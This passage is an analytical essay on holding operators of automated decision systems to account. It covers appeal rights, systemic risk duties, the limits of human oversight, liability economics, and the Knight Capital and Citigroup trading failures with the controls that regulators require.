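The UK has moved further towards contestation. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The old article allowed significant automated decisions only under the same three exceptions as in the EU. Operators can now make them on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

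In return, operators must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The law treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. The reform gives a British lender more freedom than an EU one to refuse loans by software, so the British lender's customers depend more on being able to challenge a refusal. If the appeals work badly, the reform will have removed a restriction and added little protection.

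### What a usable challenge needs

A legal right to contest is useful only if the person can exercise it. That takes at least six things:

- Notice that reaches the affected person and that they can understand. CISAC's *Challenging the Machine* emphasises that the US Supreme Court insists on understandable notice in government decisions, as part of constitutional due process.
- Reasons specific enough to answer, such as the post that broke a rule or the income figure that led to a refusal.
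- Evidence, which includes access to the operator's relevant records and a chance to submit new material.
- Deadlines for both sides. The person needs time to prepare, and the operator has to answer while a reversal can still help.
- An independent reviewer, meaning someone who did not make the original decision and gains nothing by upholding it.
- The power to reverse the decision and provide redress.

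A seventh, easily overlooked requirement is that people know they can object. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) treats telling them so as a separate notification in its account of an appeal procedure. Dignum, Michael and colleagues, in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, also warn against treating an explanation as a challenge. For example, a bank can fully explain a refusal without having anyone who will reconsider it.

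An appeal fails if any one of the six conditions above is missing. If an operator meets each condition in 90% of cases, and the failures are unrelated, only about 53% of people get all six. Hanson was not given specific reasons. The Uber drivers did not get a hearing, and the company could not show that its reviewers were able to change the result.

Independence is probably the hardest condition for an operator to meet alone. A platform that handles an appeal against a suspension is judging its own decision, whereas a card issuer that handles a dispute over a desk purchase is judging a disagreement between its customer and a shop. Having a different employee review the appeal helps, but that employee still has the same managers, who may dislike a high reversal rate.

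### Who bears the burden

Appeals may serve confident, well-informed people best. A wrongly refused claimant who is ill, works two jobs or reads the language poorly is the least able to appeal, despite having the most to gain. Even a determined person may wait a long time. In the case of the €10 phone contract, an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the credit agency had broken the law, but the EU Court did not answer how to enforce that ruling until February 2025.

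The law can reduce this burden by making the operator prove its case. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to show that a decision was fair and followed the relevant norms. This is sensible because the operator holds the records and chose the system. Under such a rule, the Uber drivers did not have to prove that nobody had reviewed their cases. Nor does the cardholder have to prove that a desk never came, which would be difficult. She has to say so, and the issuer has to investigate before it refuses.

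Groups can also do much of the work of contesting decisions. The design framework *Contestable AI by Design* provides for third parties to examine systems and request intervention on behalf of individuals and groups. The GDPR already lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain for them, and member states may allow such bodies to act without that authorisation. A trade union that sees 300 similar dismissals can spot a pattern that no single driver could, and it can spread the cost of a lawyer across its members.

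Both remedies depend on access to information, which the Digital Omnibus could restrict. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases. It found that employers could refuse data requests on broader grounds, for example by arguing that a worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might then need legal help just to obtain the records. The institute represents workers' interests, and the study predicts how courts would apply a text that may still change. The Council's first compromise draft would have allowed such refusals only where the operator could show abusive intent, according to EDRi, which still opposed the change.

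Shifting the burden of proof does not help someone who never learns of a decision. A hiring tool may lower an applicant's score without her knowledge, and she will assume that somebody else was better qualified. A union or regulator could uncover the problem by comparing many applications, but she has no reason to ask either for help.

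## The case for holding the operator to account for the whole system

A job applicant who never learns that software lowered her score cannot appeal, and a supervisor watching the software would see nothing odd about one low score among thousands. The employer could find the problem by comparing the scores of many applicants. Some scholars therefore want the operator to bear the main burden of oversight. They would ask how it designed and tested the system, how often the system is wrong and about whom, and what managers did once they knew about the errors.

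### Douek's case against judging post by post

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, applies this argument to social media. Douek criticises the common picture of a platform as a kind of court, in which moderators apply written rules to one post after another and hear appeals from users who disagree. Lawmakers who accept that picture try to make platforms accountable by giving users more procedural rights. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre", because online speech is too fast and plentiful to govern by correcting errors one at a time. The most important decisions come earlier, when staff design the system.

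Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) recalls that moderation systems enforcing a ban on mask adverts also blocked volunteers who were making masks. Each volunteer could have appealed and won, but the same filter could still have blocked the next one until someone changed it.

Douek's earlier *Governing Online Speech* (2021) argued that moderation at this scale will always involve errors, so a platform must decide what error rate is reasonable and which kind of error it prefers. Suppose software scores a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. With a low threshold for removal, the platform takes down 9,000 of the forbidden posts and 5,000 permitted ones. With a higher threshold, it takes down 6,000 forbidden posts and 500 permitted ones. The low threshold may suit threats of violence but not political satire. Appeals can restore some of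 the permitted posts but reveal little about the forbidden ones that stay up.

Douek's evidence mostly describes how platforms work, and the proposed remedies come from administrative law. They include requiring platforms to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and government relations, and to publish annual moderation plans. A new government agency would oversee the process and could develop more specific standards over time.

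Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that scholars had described moderation as a complex system for two decades. Klonick points out that Douek built the "standard picture" from only eight works, one of which was Klonick's own. That dispute is about credit and matters little for policy, but Klonick also raises three objections that matter more. Individual decisions are part of any system, so a systems approach has to include them. Treating the two as alternatives could also endanger procedural protections that users' advocates fought hard to win. Finally, a government agency that oversees the least visible parts of moderation would gain influence over what people can say.

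Douek and Klonick are closer on appeals than the tone of their exchange suggests. Douek's stated aim is to expand the tools of reform "beyond individual error correction", which leaves room for appeals, and Klonick accepts that the problems are systemic. The agency is harder to agree on. An agency that checks whether a platform measures its errors threatens speech less than one that tells the platform which errors to prefer, but the same officials could drift from the first task to the second.

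### Green's case against relying on a human overseer

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a similar argument about live control. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress an official's freedom to override it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds that all the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests people cannot. In the studies he reviews, people often follow bad advice, struggle to judge how good a prediction is, and override software in ways that add errors or bias.

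Green also argues that these policies do harm, because they make a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in Eric Loomis's case that judges could consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court relied partly on the fact that judges were free to disregard the score. If judges cannot tell when a score is wrong, that freedom protects defendants much less than the court supposed.

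Human involvement can also draw attention away from the software after a failure. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to an image from a shop's security camera. The match came with a warning that it was only an investigative lead, and the police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had done too little, but the department had chosen to give them a tool that could produce a convincing false match, and it was responsible for how they used it.

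Green would replace this reliance on individuals with "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. A benefits agency, for instance, would have to test whether its caseworkers catch wrongly stopped benefits before relying on them to do so.

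One reply to the evidence against human overseers comes from Goldenfein, who says in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that researchers draw broad conclusions from highly stylised experiments and treat every kind of overseer as the same. Goldenfein distinguishes overseers whom the law treats as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". A judge reading a risk score seems to be a final decision-maker, while the safety driver in a self-driving car is closer to a system operator. We may learn little about either from an experiment with volunteers. This objection weakens Green's claim that people in general cannot oversee algorithms, but it supports the demand that each agency test its own overseers.

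Such tests may be hard to design. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that inspectors can check documentation, cybersecurity or accuracy against set thresholds, but that these methods do not easily fit effective human oversight. If an agency cannot show that its overseers work, Green's approach would stop it from using the algorithm. That is a reasonable default for a system that sends people to prison. It is less attractive if the algorithm would make fewer mistakes than the staff who now decide alone, because the public would be left with the worse procedure.

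Policymakers have mostly not followed Green's advice. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US rules for government AI, although some of the new state laws combine it with impact assessments and agency oversight.

### How a nominal overseer absorbs the blame

An overseer who cannot prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for an automated system's failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

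At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started it, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

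A technical certificate can build in this allocation of blame from the start. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When Air France Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Because the autopilot had met its standard, only the pilots appeared to have failed.

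The clearest modern case is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its software misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for any driver to react. The driver had been looking down, and US safety investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

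The driver was at fault for not watching the road. But Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, and it had disabled the automatic emergency braking that might have compensated for a lapse of attention. If a company expects such lapses, it has to design the system to handle them.

Elish acknowledges that not every failure ends this way. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and its manufacturer. Investigators had worked for months before the press took an interest, and the technicians had no way to see the fault. Elish mainly studied press coverage of a few famous accidents, so the work shows how blame can shift but not how often it does, or whether courts usually assign blame as the press does.

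Melanie Fink, a law professor at Leiden, sees a similar danger in how public authorities use AI. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her chapter on Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The chapter groups the Act's requirements into three areas: the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and their working environment. A loan officer might have the authority to overturn a refusal and understand the score, but have only 90 seconds per file. Fink says civil servants in such a position are set up for failure, because they are formally accountable for decisions they cannot meaningfully influence.

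The Act may not do enough about the officer having only 90 seconds per file. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but its focus on providers neglects the design and context that cause the bias. The bank, not the software company, decides how many files an officer must clear in a day.

Fink still sees a role for human overseers. She thinks people are poor at checking an algorithm's accuracy but good at listening to those affected by a decision, so operators should define in advance what an overseer is for and keep their other safeguards in place. A caseworker who listens to claimants can be valuable even if she would never catch an error by looking at a screen. The agency would still be answerable for the error rate, no matter who signed the decision letter.

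### Making the operator pay, or regulating it first

The law can hold an operator to account in two main ways. It can make the operator compensate victims after harm occurs, or it can impose safety requirements in advance. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), still the standard starting point, sets out four factors that bear on the choice.

One argument for liability is that operators often know the most about the risks of their own systems. A bank usually knows more than a regulator about how its loan software behaves, and under liability the bank decides which precautions are worth their cost. But a regulator may know more about dangers that many firms share, such as a fault in a credit database they all use.

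The operator's ability to pay matters because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. A start-up with $1 million has little financial reason to treat a risk of $50 million in damage differently from a risk of $1 million. This makes the case for regulation stronger for small operators than for large platforms.

Regulation has an advantage when those responsible can escape suit because victims do not know who harmed them, or each lose too little to make a claim worthwhile. Both problems are common with automated decisions. Liability tends to cost less to administer, since courts spend money only when someone brings a claim, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful and careless firms alike. That advantage shrinks if thousands of people bring small claims separately.

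Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns the argument into mathematics. Let *x* be what an operator spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

An operator that faces only liability will instead minimise

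*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is the operator's assets. The term min(*h*, *y*) means whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. If *q* is below 1, or the harm exceeds the assets, the operator takes too little care.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the victim $1,000 and 5% of victims obtain full redress. The operator then expects to pay $50 for each wrong decision. The table uses invented error rates to show how that affects how much the operator chooses to spend on accuracy.

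| Spending per decision | Share of decisions that are wrong | Expected harm per decision | Expected redress per decision | Operator's total cost | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $50 |
| $1 | 2% | $20 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $21 |
| $5 | 1% | $10 | $0.50 | $5.50 | $15 |
| $12 | 0.5% | $5 | $0.25 | $12.25 | $17 |

The operator's cost is its spending on accuracy plus the redress it expects to pay. Society's cost is that spending plus all the harm, whoever bears it. Spending $5 per decision is best for society, but the operator does best by spending $1. Over a million decisions, spending $1 saves the operator $4 million on accuracy and costs it an extra $500,000 in redress. It also produces 10,000 more wrong decisions, which cost the victims $10 million before any redress. The operator would choose to spend $5 only if more than 40% of victims obtained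 redress.

The real incentive could be weaker or stronger than this. Restoring a suspended account costs a platform almost nothing, even if the owner has lost $1,000 of business, so successful appeals may cost the platform less than $50 per error. But a platform that makes too many mistakes may also lose users and advertisers. A benefits agency faces less of this risk because its claimants cannot go elsewhere.

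A court could in principle correct the incentive by awarding each successful claimant $20,000, twenty times the loss. The operator would then expect to pay the full $1,000 per error. But awards that large would attract false claims, and a small operator might go bankrupt before paying many of the awards.

A regulator could instead require every operator to spend at least $5 on accuracy. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how much harm each operator's errors do, so it sets one standard for the average. A firm that recommends films would then have to spend too much, and one that screens tenants would spend too little. A real regulator can reduce the problem by sorting firms into classes, as the AI Act does with its high-risk category, though firms within a class will still differ.

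Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, stresses that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. The regulator can then set a somewhat lower minimum standard, which spares the safer firms, and the threat of liability pushes the more dangerous ones above it.

Liability makes operators more careful than regulation requires only if victims have a realistic chance of redress. If 5% of them obtain it, and the regulator has set the standard for average harm, the model implies that liability will push a firm above that standard only if its errors do more than twenty times the average harm. For most operators of mass decision systems, the threat of paying for individual errors would then add nothing, and their level of care would depend almost entirely on the regulator's standard. Easier appeals with real compensation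 would therefore also make operators more careful.

### Duties that apply to the whole system

The EU's Digital Services Act is the most developed law of this kind for online platforms. Its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The assessment must consider how the platform designs its recommendation and moderation systems, so it covers the decisions that Douek wants outsiders to examine.

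The platform must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it has found. It might slow the spread of some posts, change a threshold or hire moderators who speak a neglected language. It also needs a compliance department that is independent of its operational staff.

An independent auditor checks once a year whether the platform has met its duties. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or explain why it won't and what it will do instead. The platform must publish the risk assessment and audit report, but may remove confidential information. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. Platforms must also report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, which appeals alone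 could not supply.

One weakness of these duties is that the platform writes its own risk assessment and chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and one who checks only that a procedure exists may never learn whether it works. The Digital Services Act also provides for access by outside researchers, which is a partial safeguard. Auditors could also re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

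The AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout a system's life and to run a quality management system, with documented procedures for design, testing and monitoring. Nannini and colleagues argue that a company offering AI agents should begin by listing everything each agent can do to the outside world, including the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For a recruitment agent, the list would include every rejection email it can send and every applicant it can rank.

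They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways the provider cannot trace. A test done before release would then no longer describe the system in use. This demand is stricter than asking for someone to watch the agent, since watching would not make the drift traceable. The US market access rule already puts a comparable duty on firms rather than on individual traders by requiring brokers to maintain automated checks on orders.

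### What a good average can hide

A system can perform well on average and still treat someone unjustly. Suppose software makes one decision about each of a million people and gets about 99% right. If it is wrong about 30% of a group of 20,000 people and 0.4% of everyone else, the group makes up 2% of the population but suffers about 6,000 of the roughly 9,900 errors. An auditor who looks only at the overall error rate would not see this disparity.

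Auditors can address part of this problem by measuring errors separately for each group, if they have the data and think of the right groups. This does not work for people with unusual circumstances. Someone with two surnames, three part-time jobs and a recent move from abroad may not belong to any group that anyone has thought to test. Even if the auditors find no pattern of errors, that person still has a justified complaint about the decision in her own case.

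Defenders of system-level accountability can reply that appeals leave most injustices uncorrected. In the earlier example, a platform wrongly suspends 5,000 users a day, and 1,000 of them appeal. A perfect appeals process would restore those 1,000 accounts after some delay. If the platform instead halved its error rate, 2,500 fewer people a day would lose their accounts, including many who would never have appealed. Someone who cares about injustice to individuals therefore has a strong reason to care about error rates.

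That is a good argument for spending more on accuracy, but it leaves out the other 2,500 people, who can accept that the platform has improved and still want their accounts back. A fine paid to the European Commission would not have restored Camille Hanson's business. The operator's responsibility for the whole system should therefore include running an appeals process that works, and regulators can check its speed, staffing and results as they would any other part of the system.

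## Can a person step in fast enough? Evidence from trading firms

The loss from a fast failure grows with the time people take to stop it, and that time has three parts:

loss = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a program loses $1,000 a second, and its supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice, 30 to decide and 10 to act. The firm loses $60,000, and a faster stop button could save at most $10,000 of that.

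With a hard limit, the speed of the program no longer matters much. If software refuses any order that would take the firm's holdings above $2 million, the possible loss depends on that figure and on how far prices move.

Regulators have published detailed timelines of what trading firms' staff did when fast programs went wrong. The two best-documented failures are Knight Capital's in 2012 and Citigroup's in 2022.

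### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. It lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings.

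The fault was in a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg afterwards.

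In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. On the eighth server, that signal would still start the old function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

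The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when one of Knight's systems began emailing a group of staff. The 97 emails it sent before the opening mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so the firm missed its best chance to fix the fault without rushing.

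When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending orders for purchases and sales that it had already completed. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Most of the trades stood, and Knight lost the $460 million on these positions.

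In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### Noticing was quick, but deciding was slow

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool relied entirely on people. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the firm's limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. The positions appeared in an account that collected trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly work out where they came from.

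That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate it would have passed the limit in about one second, though the actual pace in the first seconds may have been different.

The table applies Knight's average rates to shorter failures.

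| Time until the orders stop | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 5 seconds | $12 million | $850,000 |
| 30 seconds | $74 million | $5 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Nobody watching a screen could have kept the account within its limit. But disconnecting the router after five minutes would have avoided almost nine-tenths of the loss, so slow human reactions explain only a small part of it. The firm spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find the fault while the router was still trading.

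One attempted fix made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Such guidance could have spared them a difficult judgement. Suppose that disconnecting the router needlessly would have cost $1 million in lost business (an invented figure), and that five minutes of diagnosis would have cost $51 million if the fault was real. Disconnecting first is then better if the chance of a real fault is above about 2%. Few people would work that out during a crisis, but managers can do it in advance and write down the answer.

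### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The Citigroup failure began with a human mistake, and software caught most of it. On a UK bank holiday, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next almost minute by minute.

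A data feed was down that morning, which made the mistake harder to see. The trader checked a field that normally showed the value of the order. With no price available, the software had multiplied 58 million by minus one, so the field showed −58,000,000, which the trader took for the expected figure. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Most were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed all of those with one click. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which also supervised the firm, counts 65 hard-limit messages mixed in with the rest. One soft warning, at the bottom of the list, should have given the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the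 figure could not be found.

The trader then clicked "OK" in a second box to confirm the remaining orders. The box showed their total value as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had meant to sell.

The trading software divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. Within the first five minutes of selling, a broad index of European shares excluding the UK had fallen by just over 4%. The trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after selling began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

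### What each safeguard stopped

| Safeguard | What happened | Value of orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on single orders | They cancelled 58 orders before trading | $248 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | Seven orders could not enter the trading algorithm | $7 billion |
| Soft warnings and final confirmation | The trader clicked past them | None |
| Automatic suspensions | They halted 242 orders during trading | $163 billion |
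| The trader | Cancelled the order at 09:10:30 | Whatever remained unsold of $24.6 billion |
| Monitoring teams | One team sent an email at 09:31 | None |

Automatic controls and closed markets stopped about 94% of the mistaken order by value, but the $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold was still 24 times the intended amount.

The hard limits did the most to contain the error, but Citigroup had set them badly. The main one blocked any order worth more than $2 billion in a single stock, but the average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, compared with about $166,000 in the intended basket. A limit on the value of the whole basket would have cancelled everything before any of it reached the market. Citigroup had had such a limit on its New York desk since 2013 but had not added one in London. Knight similarly had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group,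 but not for its router, where it was needed.

One of the controls that suspended orders during trading was also too loose. It halted sales of a stock once the price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. A 5% threshold would have halted more orders.

The trader found the mistake partly by luck, after opening a risk report at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The report should have shown an exposure of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed an $800 million exposure that would gain if they fell, and that figure was growing rapidly. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and cancelled the order after several attempts. It took more than ten minutes for anyone at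 Citigroup to notice the problem, but the trader then stopped the sale in only about three and a half minutes. Knight's staff had noticed their problem early but took far too long to stop the router.

The trader had those minutes because the software executed the order slowly. If it had sent the entire order to the exchanges at once, checking a report ten minutes later would have helped little. Spreading an action over time can make human control possible, even if, as here, the firm did it to get a better price.

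### Why the monitors missed it

Citigroup had two teams whose job included watching for this kind of error. Because its staff were on leave, the desk that normally monitored internal orders had handed over at 08:48, eight minutes before the order went through, to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. Within six seconds the covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, one for each order that had entered the trading algorithm, and it escalated none of them. When European markets fell, its staff rang other trading desks and checked the news to find out why, without realising at first that their own bank was selling.

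The second team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the desk providing cover at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. If the trader had waited for the first email, Citigroup would have sold roughly another $2 billion of shares, assuming sales continued at the average rate before the cancellation.

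The alerts reached the first desk almost immediately, but its staff did not connect them with the fall in the market. The second team never saw most of the alerts meant for it. Slow reflexes were not the problem in either team, and doubling the staff at both desks could leave both faults in place.

Citigroup had also received an earlier warning. In May 2018, according to the PRA, a client wanted to move a large shareholding to the bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same time. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too big. The monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got the first part through before the closing auction ended. It didn't see the rejected sale until the auction was over, so Citigroup had bought 2 million shares with no matching sale and lost $2.7 million. The desk's software did not rank alerts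 by size or show that the two orders belonged together.

The two regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total for the failings around the 2022 incident. The PRA considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were poor, as had the firm's own risk and compliance staff.

### The American rule on market access

US and European regulators require trading firms to block bad orders automatically before they reach the market. The US requirement is Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule, which dates from November 2010, six months after that year's flash crash. It applies to brokers that trade directly on exchanges or let customers do so through them.

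The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls reasonably designed to reject two kinds of order. The first would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The second looks like a mistake because its price or size is out of range or because it duplicates an earlier order. The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't leave them to the customers whose orders it checks.

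The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) also requires the broker to review the controls at least once a year, and the broker's chief executive to certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. Certification makes it harder for a firm to blame a failure on whoever was at the screen, which is the danger Elish describes in her work on moral crumple zones.

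Knight's experience shows that a signature alone can achieve little. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, but the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied. According to the SEC, this was a drafting error that he did not notice, and he believed he was making the required certification. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements to him.

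The reviews behind the wording mattered more than the wording itself. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so they had no reason to notice that it lacked a control. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send mistaken orders.

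Knight was the first firm charged under the rule, and it paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), much less than the $460 million it had already lost. Unlike a platform that wrongly suspends an account, which leaves most of the loss with the user, a trading firm bears much of the cost of its own mistakes. Knight still neglected cheap precautions, such as having a second technician check the installation. The prospect of paying for the harm may not make an operator careful if its managers have not imagined the failure.

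The rule remains in force, and its cost seems modest. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports an official estimate that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year complying with it. Staff time, hardware and software cost the brokers a combined total of about $46 million a year, a tenth of what Knight lost.

### The EU's stop function and automatic blocks

The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. For this to work, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. Staff at Knight lacked this kind of information when they tried to trace the positions building up in their account. Cancelling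 unexecuted orders also does not reverse trades that have already gone through.

The regulation also requires firms to have automatic controls, so they don't depend on someone pressing stop in time. Their software must block orders with an abnormal price, value or size, and limit the number of messages they send. Another control must count how many times an algorithm has repeated the same strategy and, at a preset number, shut down the trading system until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

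A firm can override its controls and submit a blocked order, but only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management function has to verify the request, and a designated person has to authorise it.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must also both monitor trading as it happens, with systems that produce alerts within five seconds of the event. In five seconds at Knight's average rate, a firm would build up $12 million of unwanted positions, six times the limit on Knight's account. The alert can help stop a failure that is already under way, but the automatic block has to contain the first few seconds.

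A requirement to monitor trading doesn't ensure that the monitors see the alerts they need. The FCA notes that Citigroup set up its second monitoring team in 2018 in response to the requirement for independent real-time monitoring. But the team's software hid nearly all the relevant alerts.

### What European regulators now expect

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, published guidance on how to apply these rules, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing is not binding, but it shows firms what their supervisors are likely to look for. It followed a joint review of firms' controls in 2024, prompted by the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had built automatic controls into their trading, but the way they ran them varied and was not always robust.

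The guidance requires hard limits and strongly recommends soft warnings. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as hard, and traders must not be able to get around one by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Any change to a hard limit should involve risk management and compliance.

ESMA recommends that dismissing a soft warning take some effort, such as retyping the order details. This might not have stopped Citigroup's mistaken order, since a trader who typed 58 million into the wrong box could easily do it again. Typing the total value, $196 billion, would have been a better test. ESMA also recommends that a burst of soft warnings alert the monitoring staff, so that someone else knows when a trader clicks past hundreds of them.

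ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of small orders against the original order, as well as checking each small order. This recommended check would have caught the fault at Knight, where each of the router's small orders could look normal even though together they far exceeded what customers had asked for. Similarly, an operator that limits each of an AI agent's payments to $500 also needs to limit the total, or the agent could make a thousand such payments.

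The guidance is more tentative about AI. The existing trading rules do not specifically mention it, so ESMA asks supervisors to check whether firms cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment the rules already require. A firm should be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. It should also watch for small adjustments to a model that add up to a large, untested change. If AI generates signals for a conventional trading program, the firm should account for the risk of bad signals when it sets its hard limits.

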